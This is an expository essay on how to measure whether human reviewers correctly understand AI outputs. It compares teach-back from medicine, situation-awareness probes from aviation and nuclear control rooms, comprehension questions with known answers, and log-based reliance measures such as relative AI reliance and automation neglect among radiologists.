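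In an emergency department, staff spent an average of 3 minutes 11 seconds explaining a patient's discharge, and teach-back added another 1 minute 39 seconds, according to *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information*. At 1 minute 39 seconds each, a reviewer who approved 100 AI outputs a day would spend two and three-quarter hours explaining them, not counting the time needed to mark the explanations. Teach-back is therefore more practical for a sample of outputs, or for the few with high stakes.

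### How often clinicians check

Doctors seem to use teach-back much less than its reputation suggests. *Closing the loop* (Schillinger et al., 2003) analysed recordings of visits between 38 doctors at a public hospital and 74 patients with diabetes and low health literacy. Doctors checked whether the patient had remembered or understood a new idea in only 12 of 61 visits. They introduced 124 new ideas and checked 15 of them, or 12%. These figures include any check of recall or comprehension, so proper teach-back must have been at least as rare.

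The recordings are more than twenty years old and come from one hospital. More recent evidence on this point is weaker. One expert interviewed for *Expert recommendations on sharing medical information with patients* guessed that "maybe 20%" of doctors use teach-back.

Clinicians may skip the check because they think their patients have already understood them. The systematic review *Teach-back* cites a study in which 77% of doctors believed their patients knew their diagnosis, but only 57% of patients could state it correctly. AHRQ quotes a clinician at a children's practice who learned only by trying the method that a mother could not repeat any of the instructions.

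### Handing over patients

A doctor who takes over a colleague's patients at the end of a shift is a better stand-in than a patient for someone who reviews AI outputs for a living. The doctor knows the subject, often has written notes, and will act on what she thinks she was told.

Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010), in *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*, interviewed first-year children's doctors in Chicago about 72 patients. They asked each outgoing doctor what the incoming one would name as the most important information about each patient, then asked the incoming doctor. In 60% of cases, the item the outgoing doctor considered most important had not got through. The two doctors also disagreed about the reasons behind 60% of items, such as why a patient was on a particular drug.

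UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (2010) describes handovers held under good conditions, in a dedicated room and supervised by more experienced doctors. The interns could also consult their written notes during the interviews. Although communication often failed, both sides rated its quality highly.

But the 60% is not a misreading rate, because the researchers asked the incoming doctors to list the most important points. A doctor who understood a point but thought it minor would have left it out, so some of the gap must reflect differences in clinical judgement. The disagreement about reasons is harder to explain this way, because there both doctors were talking about why something mattered.

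The kind of information made a large difference. Tasks were conveyed successfully 65% of the time and advice on what to do if something happened 69% of the time, but plain facts about the patient only 38% of the time. This is discouraging for anyone who reviews AI reports, because these often consist mainly of facts and leave the reader to work out what to do. It also suggests a simple improvement, having the model include what each finding means for the decision.

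Some hospitals have made restatement part of the handover. In the I-PASS system, whose name is a mnemonic for its steps, the last S stands for "synthesis by receiver", meaning that the incoming doctor sums up what she has heard. This step is easy to leave out. In *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, every participant asked clarifying questions, but only one gave a summary, and only for one case. Emergency staff quoted in *Adapting the I-PASS Handoff Program for Emergency Department Inter-Shift Handoffs* worried that the handover would take too long, and the adapted version puts a very brief summary at the end, after all the patients have been discussed. By then the incoming doctor may have been told about a dozen patients, and a brief summary can hardly show how she understood each one.

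Ambulance crews in Scotland report getting more of a response. In a survey described in *Critcomms*, 51% said that the people who took over their patients read the information back, although a spoken "thank you" was more common. But reading information back is a weaker check than explaining it in one's own words, and the crews were reporting from memory.

These studies show that trained people lose a good deal of information at handover and seldom restate it. None of the studies tested experts' explanations against an independent measure of what the experts had understood. It is reasonable to guess that restating the information would have exposed the losses, but this still needs testing.

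### Language models as examiners

If marking takes too long, a language model could do it. The model could also ask the questions, but chatbots don't seem to do this unless someone tells them to. *Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information* found that chatbots explaining cancer operations almost never checked whether the user had understood. The one exception was a reply in which ChatGPT offered help understanding a pathology result. *DischargeSim* (2025), a test of how well models explain a hospital stay to simulated patients, notes that developers seldom build teach-back into such systems or evaluate it.

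*DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing an automated version of this method. Eight language models explained discharge instructions to patients played by another language model. After each conversation, the simulated patient answered six open questions on matters such as its diagnosis and when to return to hospital. Before it answered, the researchers removed the medical details from its prompt, so that it had to rely on the conversation. Another model then marked each answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect.

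As a check, doctors marked the answers from 25 cases. They agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.82, and the model agreed with them at 0.62. These kappas are weighted, so confusing "correct" with "incorrect" counts for more than confusing either with "partly correct". The model was a usable marker but clearly worse than a second doctor. Jang and colleagues consider this level of agreement adequate for screening systems before people test them, but it would be an unreliable basis for deciding whether a particular reviewer had understood a particular report.

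In one of their results, every model scored worst with simulated patients whose assigned personality was distrustful. The best, GPT-5.5, fell from 0.80 with neutral patients to 0.53 with distrustful ones. Scores were low mostly because the distrustful patients failed to restate the diagnosis, but they may have been refusing to accept it rather than failing to understand it. Asking "What did the doctor say you have?" instead of "What do you have?" would better separate disbelief from misreading.

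Language models have also marked explanations by real people. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026) had four models mark 122 case summaries written by medical students. Writing such a summary is much like teach-back, because the student turns a patient's story into a short medical description. With the best instructions, which included marked examples and the reasons for the marks, the models matched the experts' scores 60% to 77% of the time.

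Claude Sonnet 4 gave almost the same marks each time it repeated the task, yet it matched the experts only 71% of the time. A model can repeat the same mistakes, so running it five times doesn't replace checking its marks against people's. These models were fairly old when the results appeared in October 2026. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025 and the others are older, so current models may well do better.

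The models did better on yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the summary was factually accurate, than on those with three levels. The three-level criteria were also vaguer, so the number of levels may not be the reason. Still, the heart-attack scheme is easy to break into yes-or-no questions that leave a model little room for interpretation: does the answer give a number of patients, and if so, is it about 10 in 1,000? Clear guidance helps human markers too. In *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading*, three doctors who marked 902 exam answers agreed at a weighted kappa of 0.90.

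Spoken answers would add another source of error, which reviewers of AI outputs can avoid by typing. *AI-Augmented Teach-Back in Dentistry*, a proposal for software that listens to patients' explanations, cites studies in which speech recognition got 10% to 15% of words wrong in clinical conversations. It argues that small slips seldom change the meaning. That is true of most words, but if "fifteen" is transcribed as "fifty", a marker checking for that number could mark a correct answer wrong.

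Correcting a misreading rate for marking errors requires the marker's sensitivity and specificity, whoever does the marking. Kappa is not enough, because two markers with the same kappa can err in opposite directions. One might pass too many vague answers, while the other might fail too many unusual ones.

### From patients to professionals

The percentages from the drug-label study should not be applied to professional reviewers, because Davis and colleagues deliberately went to clinics where many patients had trouble reading, and a cardiologist will not misread "twice daily". The mechanism probably applies to professionals too, since the gynaecologists who misread the benefit of breast screening were experts in the subject.

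Misunderstanding may be even harder to detect in professionals. A patient who is confused by a label often sounds confused, but a doctor with years of practice in talking about relative risks can summarize a trial smoothly without having worked out what it means for her patients. Testers therefore need to mark experts more strictly and have them restate the result in a different form, such as numbers of patients instead of percentages.

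Reviewers may also resent being asked to explain an output back. One expert in the interview study said that teach-back can sound condescending even to patients, as in "Tell me what I just told you." AHRQ responds by putting the blame on the explanation, which is often fair for AI outputs. If five in ten reviewers misread the same sentence, someone should rewrite it. But a reviewer who is legally responsible for what she signs will find it hard to believe that nobody is judging her, particularly if a wrong answer delays her work.

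A nurse who explains a dressing knows what she meant and can recognise when a patient explains it back wrongly. Letting a language model judge explanations of its own report in the same way would be unwise, because where the report's wording is ambiguous, the model may accept either reading or mark a sensible one wrong.

The reviewer can have a language model write the explanation for her. She can paste in the report, ask for the result in plain English per 1,000 patients, and hand in a flawless answer that she has barely read. Patients in a waiting room in 2003 could not do that, so the medical evidence doesn't show how often it would happen. Asking her to explain the report aloud, away from her screen, would prevent it but would take up someone else's time.

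## The case for questions with known answers

Teach-back needs someone to judge each explanation, and judges sometimes disagree. A tester can avoid this by asking a comprehension probe, a question whose right answer she has fixed in advance. Suppose she asks how many heart attacks the drug would prevent among 1,000 patients, and the right answer is 10. A reply of 250 is wrong no matter who marks it, and a computer can do the marking.

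All reviewers answer the same question and are marked the same way, so their answers can be combined into an error rate. If 60 of 500 reviewers give 250 as the answer, 12% have apparently misread the size of the benefit, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. The company behind the model could reword the report, ask another 500 reviewers the same question and see whether the figure falls.

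A wrong answer also gives a good idea of what went wrong. Someone who answers 250 has very likely taken the 25% as a share of all patients, so the company would know which sentence to rewrite.

### Freezing the simulation

Researchers began using questions like these in the 1980s to measure pilots' situation awareness, meaning how well they understood what was happening around them. Mica Endsley, who developed the best-known method, divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the facts, understanding what they mean and predicting what will happen next. A fighter pilot might notice an aircraft on his display, realise that it is hostile and work out where it will be in a minute.

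Her method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which she describes in *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995), a volume of conference papers. Researchers first analyse the pilot's job to list everything he needs to know, then write questions covering all of it. The pilot practises answering them and then flies a mission in a simulator. At a random moment, the experimenter freezes the simulation and blanks the displays. The pilot answers as many randomly chosen questions as he can in a fixed time, such as two minutes, and guesses if he is unsure. Then the mission resumes.

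Afterwards the researchers compare the pilot's answers with the simulator's records. When the records aren't enough to answer a question, an expert with access to all the information answers it. The researchers allow some tolerance, so an answer about ground speed might count as correct if it is within 10 mph of the true value. Questions left blank count as wrong.

The timing and selection are random so that pilots can't prepare. Endsley warns that people shift their attention to whatever they expect questions about, so an apparent improvement in one area may have come from neglecting another. Likewise, reviewers who learn that the test always concerns the size of the benefit will study the sentence that states it and skim the rest of the AI output.

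Stephen Collier and Knut Follesø, writing in Garland and Endsley's volume, adapted the method for nuclear control rooms. They wrote 105 questions about 35 measurements, such as the level in the pressuriser. For each measurement they asked how it had changed recently, how it compared with normal and how it would change over the next few minutes. Operators chose from fixed answers such as "increase", "same" and "decrease".

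Collier and Follesø counted both the real changes an operator reported and his false alarms, where he reported a change that had not happened. They needed the second count because an operator who reports a change every time will catch every real one. They used the two counts to calculate how well he could tell a change from a steady reading and, separately, how inclined he was to report a change. In one of their studies, which had only six participants, the people they expected to be most competent scored highest.

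### Asking people while they work

Blanking the displays turns SAGAT partly into a memory test. An air traffic controller who knows where to find an aircraft's call sign doesn't need to remember it. In *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999) tried both SAGAT and the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which leaves the displays on, with twelve experienced controllers.

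In SPAM, a telephone rings while the controller is directing simulated traffic. When he picks up, the experimenter asks a question with two possible answers, such as which of two flights is lower, and times the reply. Most answers are right because the controller can look at his screen, so the main measure is speed. A controller who has to search for the answer takes longer than one who already knows it. In this study, controllers took almost ten seconds to pick up the phone and another four to answer the question.

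But a controller who understands the traffic well may also reply slowly because he is busy. He can also delay picking up the phone, in which case the question reaches him at a quieter moment than the experimenter intended. Response times would be even harder to interpret for a written report, because a careful reviewer may answer slowly after going back to check the figure.

### Testing the probes

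Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, pooled 243 studies and found a sensitivity of 94% for SAGAT and 64% for SPAM. Sensitivity is the share of studies in which the method detected a difference the researchers expected, such as one between two display designs. A method can detect differences between group averages and still misjudge many individuals.

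The 94% is also a favourable figure, because it covers only the 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended, with proper freezes, enough participants and separate scores for different questions or levels. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026), an overview of 14 earlier reviews, reports that SAGAT picked up the expected difference in 85.5% of all 152 studies. Leaving out the other studies is reasonable, but the 94% comes from the person who invented the method. Moens and colleagues recommend SAGAT as the best current practice but note how little evidence there is on its reliability.

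*Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems* provides some independent support. It compared three methods on a planning task, and only the questions asked during a freeze correlated with how well people did the task. It also found that the three methods did not correlate with one another, which suggests that they were measuring different things.

Durso and colleagues found that correct answers can go with better or worse performance, depending on the question. They measured controllers' efficiency by counting the control actions remaining when the session ended. Controllers who correctly answered more SAGAT questions about the future had fewer actions left, but those who correctly answered more about the present had more left. The four who did well only on the present averaged 24 remaining actions, while the two who did well only on the future averaged 8. These groups are tiny, but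 the researchers offer the plausible explanation that some controllers concentrate on current traffic and neglect what is coming.

The researchers also planted errors in other sessions, including wrong read-backs by pilots. None of the probes predicted how many of these errors a controller working alone would catch. This is a reason to test reviewers by asking what a figure means for the decision instead of checking whether they noticed every figure in the report.

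Researchers disagree about whether the interruptions affect people's work. Endsley had six former fighter pilots fly 90 simulated missions, and they shot down about as many enemies whether or not they expected a freeze. They weren't shot down significantly more often either, but a test that small could easily miss a modest effect. One review covered by Moens and colleagues found that SPAM harmed performance or increased workload in 6 of 15 studies and that SAGAT did so in none of 11. Other researchers describe SAGAT's freezes as intrusive. Interruptions are less of a problem with AI reports, because the text doesn't change while the reviewer answers questions.

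### Predicting what a model will do

Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI decisions understandable, also use questions with known answers. In forward simulation, people study how a model behaves and then predict its output for a new case. In counterfactual simulation, they predict how changing a case they have seen, such as giving a loan applicant fewer debts, would alter the output. The tester runs the model to get the right answer.

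*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) used both kinds of task with 200 lay people and a model that predicts income. Participants first made predictions for ten people from intuition alone. They then studied ten cases with explanations, and after each one they predicted the outcome for an altered version with the changes highlighted. Finally, they predicted the model's output for the original ten people. Participants who could choose questions from a list to ask a chatbot ended up predicting the model's output better than those who received all the explanations in a single report.

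The first round matters because people can often guess right without understanding the model. Anyone might guess that a person with a degree earns more, and a model trained on real incomes will probably predict the same. Mindlin and colleagues cite earlier work by Hase and Bansal, which also tested people before and after they saw explanations and found no clear evidence that every kind of explanation helps.

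These tasks measure how well people know the model, not how well they understand a particular output. The heart-attack reviewer might understand her report perfectly and still be unable to predict what the model would write about another drug. A colleague who has used the model for months might predict the report's conclusion without opening it.

Misreading can even improve someone's predictions. In Xuan and colleagues' interviews about credit decisions, all nine participants assumed that the curves for one applicant also applied to others. The chart didn't support that, but if the model happened to treat the next applicant the same way, participants would predict the score correctly and appear to have understood the chart.

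Some questions about how a prediction would change test whether a person can read the output, because the output contains the answer. If a chart shows how a patient's predicted risk varies with her blood sugar, a tester can ask what the prediction would be if her blood sugar were higher. The patient only has to find the right point on the chart.

### Questions an explanation cannot answer

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) directly tested how people interpret explanations. They showed 200 people in Britain, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning, explanations of a model that predicted someone's risk of a chronic disease. They used two simple types of model whose workings are fully visible, so they could make sure every explanation was accurate. Participants' wrong conclusions therefore could not have been caused by explanations that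 misdescribed the model.

Each participant saw four kinds of explanation:

- A bar chart of feature importance showed how much the model relied on each measurement overall, such as blood sugar or body mass index (BMI).
- A decision surface was a map of how one person's prediction would change as two measurements varied.
- A counterfactual explanation was a sentence giving the smallest change that would alter the prediction.
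- The model itself appeared as a tree diagram or an equation.

Participants saw two statements with each explanation and could mark each one "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation showed whether one statement was true or false. The other was an out-of-scope question, which sounded relevant but could not be answered from the explanation. For example, participants who saw the decision surface had to judge whether BMI and glucose were the most influential of all seven measurements, but the map covered only those two.

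| Explanation | Right on the answerable question | Right on the out-of-scope question |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | About 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | About 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | About 27% |

The three approximate figures are estimates from the regression coefficients that Xuan and colleagues published. Someone choosing at random among the three answers would be right a third of the time. People did worse than that on three of the four out-of-scope questions because they read into the explanation an answer it didn't contain.

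People who did well on the answerable questions did no better on the out-of-scope ones, so a tester who asked only about the explanation's contents would have learned nothing about this kind of misreading. For feature importance and the model itself, participants who were misled by the out-of-scope statement were more confident than those who recognized that they couldn't tell.

It helps to count false alarms, as Collier and Follesø did. Participants chose "cannot infer" an average of 1.9 times in eight questions. The estimates in the table imply that they chose it for about 28% of the out-of-scope questions, where it was correct, and only slightly less often, about 19% of the time, for the answerable ones.

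Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people find easiest are also the most misleading. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears, because each explanation had only one out-of-scope topic, and some topics may have been more likely to draw wrong answers. For feature importance, the out-of-scope statement was that raising a person's BMI and insulin would raise their predicted risk of diabetes. The chart didn't show the direction of either effect, but many people would agree with the statement because of what they already know about diabetes. Some of them may have read the chart correctly and ignored the instruction to rely on it. Replacing BMI with an invented measurement would show how many people did this.

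Experts also misread explanations. In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists widely misused interpretability tools, as Xuan and colleagues later recounted.

That paper, from 2026, helps explain how the mistakes arise. In the interviews, the researchers again mixed answerable and out-of-scope questions, but this time they asked people for their reasons. Seven of the nine people assumed that a feature named in a counterfactual explanation, such as the number of loans, must have mattered most to the original score. Four thought a feature that had lowered the score needed to go up.

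The researchers then showed people all three explanations side by side, which together answered every question, but people often kept their first interpretation. One participant had inferred the most important features from a chart that couldn't show them, then took a second chart's apparent agreement as confirmation. More information did not fix the misreading because nobody had told these people that their inference was unsound. The team later tested a chatbot that points out unsound inferences. Other researchers have asked people questions with known answers about a language model's reasoning text as they read it.

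### Doctors and test results

*Communicating accuracy of tests to general practitioners* is a closer comparison to the heart-attack report than credit scores or bar charts are. It tested whether 263 doctors at three medical conferences in Switzerland knew what the accuracy figures for a medical test meant and whether they could use them.

A test's sensitivity can be very different from its positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who have the disease. Suppose 10 in 1,000 people have a disease, and a test flags 8 of those 10 but also 99 of the 990 healthy people. Its sensitivity is 80%, but only 8 of the 107 people it flags, or about 7%, have the disease.

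Given a choice of definitions, 76% of the doctors picked the right one for sensitivity and 61% for predictive value. Only 22% chose the right answer when they had to apply the figures to a screening test. A tester who asked only for definitions would have concluded that most of these doctors could interpret a test result.

The study also compared ways of presenting the same result. The doctors read about a patient with a positive test and estimated how likely she was to have the disease. Some got only the result, some also got the test's sensitivity and specificity, and some got a likelihood ratio in plain language. In the example above, that would mean telling them that a positive result is eight times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. The plain-language version led to more accurate estimates, so much of the difficulty came from the wording, as with the drug labels.

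A doctor can interpret a test result correctly and still misjudge the chance of disease if her estimate before the test was wrong. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021) describes a survey of 553 American clinicians, who estimated the chance of disease before and after a test in four common situations, including pneumonia and breast cancer screening. Their estimates before testing were too high in all four. Someone testing doctors' understanding can't distinguish that mistake from a misreading of the result if she asks only for the final estimate, so she should either provide the starting risk or ask for it too.

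### Four questions about the heart-attack report

The report on the heart-attack drug gives both risks, so a tester can write questions with definite answers. The set below would fit on one screen.

| Question | Right answer | Tempting wrong answer | Misreading behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If 1,000 patients like these took the drug, how many fewer would have a heart attack in the period covered? | 10 | 250 | The 25% is a share of all patients. |
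| Of 1,000 patients who take the drug, how many would still have a heart attack? | 30 | 10 | The drug lowers the risk *by* 3 points, not *to* 3%. |
| How long is the period covered? | Ten years | One year | The benefit comes every year. |
| Going only by the report, does the drug help patients live longer? | Cannot tell | Yes | Fewer heart attacks must mean fewer deaths. |

The heart-attack reviewer would probably answer 250 to the first question and get the next two right, since she remembers the 3% and the ten years. A reviewer who confused "to" with "by" would answer 30 to the first question and 10 to the second. The questions therefore distinguish two reviewers who are both wrong about the benefit but need different corrections.

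The last question can't be answered from the report, which covers heart attacks and gives no figures for deaths. "Cannot tell" has to be an option for all four questions, because offering it only on the last would give the answer away. A cautious reviewer could still get the last question right by choosing "Cannot tell" every time, so the tester should give her credit for that answer only if she gives definite answers to the other three.

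The words "going only by the report" are there for the cardiologist who knows from other trials that similar drugs prolong life.

Out-of-scope questions are easy to write badly. A tester might ask what the drug would do for a patient whose ten-year risk is 20% and count "cannot tell" as correct, since the report covers only patients whose risk is 4%. But doctors often assume that a relative reduction stays about the same across groups, so a sensible doctor might answer 15%. Before using such a question, the tester should try it on several competent people who have the report in front of them, and drop it if their answers differ.

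### Unforeseen misreadings, guesses and memory

A question can only catch a misreading that somebody thought to ask about. If the trials behind the report included only men, a reviewer who assumes the result also applies to women could still answer all four questions correctly. A misreading rate based on four questions covers only four misreadings, so the rate for the whole report may be much higher.

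Testers can reduce this problem by finding out what people get wrong before writing the questions. They could ask twenty reviewers to explain the report in their own words, collect the mistakes and turn the common ones into questions for everyone else. The credit interviews would be a good source of wrong answers for a questionnaire. For example, one participant thought that the steepest curve marked the feature with the biggest effect. Teach-back is slow but can reveal mistakes that testers didn't expect, and they can then use fixed questions to measure how common those mistakes are.

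Writing the questions also takes work, and Moens and colleagues point out that probes are harder to reuse than rating scales. A reviewer who approves 100 different outputs a day would need a new set for each. Where the outputs follow a pattern, as reports on drug trials do, the tester could keep the questions and change the numbers. A language model could draft questions and answers for the rest, but somebody would have to check the answers against the evidence, because reviewers who understood the output would fail if the model's answer were wrong.

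The other common complaint about multiple choice is that people can guess. Someone picking at random from five options has a 20% chance of getting one question right, but only a 4% chance of getting two right, so asking about an important point in two ways catches most lucky guesses. The usual correction for guessing helps less, because people who misread the output tend to choose the same wrong answer.

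For figures, it is better to have reviewers type a number. They then have no options to pick from, and a computer can still mark the reply, with a tolerance like the one in SAGAT. Listed options can also influence reviewers. A reviewer who sees 10 in a list may realise her mistake, and one who sees 250 may begin to doubt a correct reading. Typed answers can also reveal misreadings that nobody predicted, so if thirty people enter 75, the tester should find out why.

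Some wrong answers come from bad arithmetic. A reviewer who types 100 may have understood the report but misplaced a decimal point, so the tester should count such answers separately from answers of 250 until she knows more.

Memory is easier to deal with when testing people on a report than in a cockpit, because the tester can leave the text on the screen as long as the answers aren't printed there. The answer to the third question in the table, "ten years", is printed in the text, so that question is useful mainly for catching people who didn't read carefully. The first question is much better because people can't answer it by copying the 25% or the 3%.

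But as with teach-back, the question may lead the reviewer to notice her mistake, type 10 and pass. Many of the Swiss doctors failed even though a question had prompted them to think, so probes will still catch plenty of misreadings. But probes cannot show what someone believed before reading the question. To learn that, the tester needs earlier evidence, such as what the reviewer told her patients about the drug.

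## The case for judging reviewers by what they do

What a doctor tells her patients about a drug and the dose she orders are both evidence of how she understood a report on it, and this evidence can be collected without questioning her. People who favour behavioural proxies would judge her understanding by such actions, because a misunderstanding does harm only through what people do.

The patients who could state a drug label's instruction but not count out the right number of pills give some support to judging reviewers by what they do, since a patient's health depends on the pills he takes rather than what he tells the pharmacist. Conversely, an experienced doctor may prescribe sensibly but struggle to answer a question about relative risk.

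Computers also record many actions anyway, so collecting the data takes almost no extra work. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists while a hospital system introduced an AI tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The researchers didn't have to interrupt anyone. Explaining 100,000 scans back would have taken 2,750 hours at the pace of teach-back in the emergency department. The radiologists were also doing their ordinary work, so they had no test to prepare for.

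### What a log can show

A log can contain several kinds of action, and each has more than one explanation.

| Action | What it can show | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the output | The reviewer was willing to let it through. | She already agreed, or she didn't read it. |
| Overriding it | She disagreed with what she took it to say. | She pressed the wrong button, or followed a colleague's advice. |
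| Switching to the AI's answer | The output changed her mind. | She deferred to the AI without reading its reasons. |
| Reading time | If it is very short, she can't have read the output. | A long time could mean care, confusion or a phone call. |
| Asking follow-up questions | She was unsure about a particular point. | She was curious about something else. |
| The next action | What she took the output to mean, if different readings call for different actions. | She had other information. |

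Reading time is most useful for ruling out understanding. Someone who approves a ten-page report after three seconds has not understood it, but someone who spends ten minutes on it may or may not have. Code-review activity, such as the number of comments a programmer leaves, has the same weakness.

The radiologists' records show how hard it is to interpret acceptance. When the AI found a clot, the radiologist saw an alert, and the software recorded whether she hovered over it. Radiologists who hovered over about 8% of alerts agreed with the AI's positive findings 81% of the time, as did those who hovered over 45%. Those in between, who hovered over 26%, agreed 91% of the time. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the 8% group was bypassing the alerts and the 45% group was vetting them. If so, two very different ways of working produced the same agreement rate.

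Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12% in the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking.

Misreading probably explains little of this, because the tool only reported whether it had detected a clot and showed a picture of the suspicious area. Radiologists can hardly mistake "clot" for "no clot", so they probably disagreed mostly because they didn't believe the tool. We couldn't safely assume the same about a ten-page report, which is easier to misread.

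### Switching to the AI's answer

The simplest measure of reliance is the share of a reviewer's decisions that match the AI's. This is a poor measure of the AI's influence, because the reviewer might have made the same decisions without the AI. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore measures appropriate reliance only in cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first.

The measure closest to the subject of misreading is relative AI reliance. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the definition, which it credits to Schemmer and colleagues. The reviewer answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice and answers again. The researchers keep only the cases in which her first answer was wrong and the AI was right:

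relative AI reliance = cases where she then gives the right answer / all cases where she was first wrong and the AI was right

Suppose there are 200 such cases and reviewers switch to the right answer in 130 of them. Relative AI reliance is then 65%. In the other 70 cases (35%), the reviewer saw correct advice and still gave a wrong answer.

That 35% mixes at least three kinds of case, since reviewers may have misread the advice, understood but disbelieved it, or never read it. They might have misread it in 20 cases, disbelieved it in 35 and never read it in 15, or they might have misread it in 50 and disbelieved or ignored it in 20. Both splits would produce the same 65%, so the 35% can't be treated as a misreading rate. When chatbot users drop a correct suggestion, their final answers don't show which of these happened either.

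The share of people who misread the advice could also be higher than 35%, because some of those who switched may have misread it too. A doctor who had decided against the heart-attack drug might change her mind because she wrongly thinks it spares 25 patients in 100, and she would still count as a success if prescribing is the right decision.

The measure also leaves out cases where the reviewer's first answer was right. If the AI gave 1,000 correct outputs and reviewers' first answers were wrong on 200 of them, the score doesn't measure how they read the other 800.

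Researchers more often attribute the rejection of correct advice to people's attitudes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance, mentions people's confidence in their own ability and a belief that the system's advice is inferior. These attitudes explain disbelief well, but a reviewer who trusts the AI completely can still reject its advice if she has misread it.

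A rise in the score doesn't necessarily mean better understanding either. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding written explanations to AI advice improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not measurably differ between correct and incorrect advice. People corrected the AI's mistakes 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations may simply have made the advice more persuasive.

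Calculating relative AI reliance also poses a practical problem, because researchers need the reviewer's answer from before she saw the AI's. In ordinary work she usually sees the AI's output straight away, so researchers have to make her answer every question twice, which gives up much of the advantage of using logs.

### Relying on the AI in the wrong cases

A reviewer can follow the AI too often, too rarely, or about as often as she should but in the wrong cases. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) work out how much each mistake worsens her decisions.

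They define the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from her own. They then compare her results with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly.

Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about 100 scans, each with a yes-or-no answer, so exactly one of them is right each time. Fifty scans are sharp, and the AI is right about 45 of those. The other fifty are blurred, and it is right about only 15. The calculation needs four scores:

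- Always following the AI gives 60 right answers, and always following the doctor gives 40. The better of these, 60, is the baseline.
- The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on sharp scans and the doctor on blurred ones, which gives 45 + 35 = 80.
- The real doctor follows the AI on 60 scans, 40 sharp and 20 blurred. On average she gets 64 right.
- If the ideal decision-maker also had to follow the AI on 60 scans, she would choose all 50 sharp ones and 10 blurred ones, and get 76 right.

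Good use of both sources of advice could therefore add 20 right answers to the baseline. The doctor loses 80 − 76 = 4 of these by following the AI too often, a reliance loss of 20%. The doctor loses another 76 − 64 = 12 by following it on the wrong scans. Guo and colleagues call this a discrimination loss, and here it is 60%.

Guo and colleagues used the distinction to reinterpret an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations of the AI's answers had not improved performance, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did rely on it too much but lost very little by doing so. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept.

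In another experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better than they were that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their opinions. People who were told the AI's accuracy and people who saw its reasoning as a heat map over the text had similar reliance losses, but the first group had a smaller discrimination loss.

Neither loss measures misreading alone. A reviewer who misreads some outputs and not others will follow the AI in the wrong cases, which adds to the discrimination loss. A reviewer who reads every output correctly but misjudges the scans will also add to it. A reviewer who always misreads a certain phrase as a warning may follow the AI too rarely, and part of the resulting loss will appear as reliance loss. The method is good at measuring the losses from poor decisions, but researchers still have to ask people how they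 understood the advice.

### Radiologists who discounted the AI

Experts can lose much of the value of good advice even when they don't ignore it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, sometimes showing them an AI's estimates as well. They treated the combined judgement of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer.

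The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, yet showing them its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average. They did pay attention to the estimates, since the gap between their own and the AI's shrank by about 18%. Seeing the AI's estimates made participants more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and less accurate when it was uncertain.

To explain this, Agarwal's team modelled how each radiologist combined her own opinion with the AI's. In a simplified form,

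odds after seeing the AI = odds before × (strength of the AI's evidence)^b

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's prediction is if the patient has the condition than if they don't. A radiologist who gives the evidence its proper weight has a b of 1. A b below 1 means the radiologist gives it too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect.

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction is six times as likely if the disease is present as if it is absent. Her odds should become 6 to 4, a probability of 60%. If b is 0.5, she multiplies her odds by only the square root of six. Her estimate then rises to about 38%, so she still thinks the patient is probably healthy.

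In the model that best fitted the data, b was below 1 and the radiologists treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own. Both opinions came largely from the same X-ray, so the radiologists were counting some of the evidence twice.

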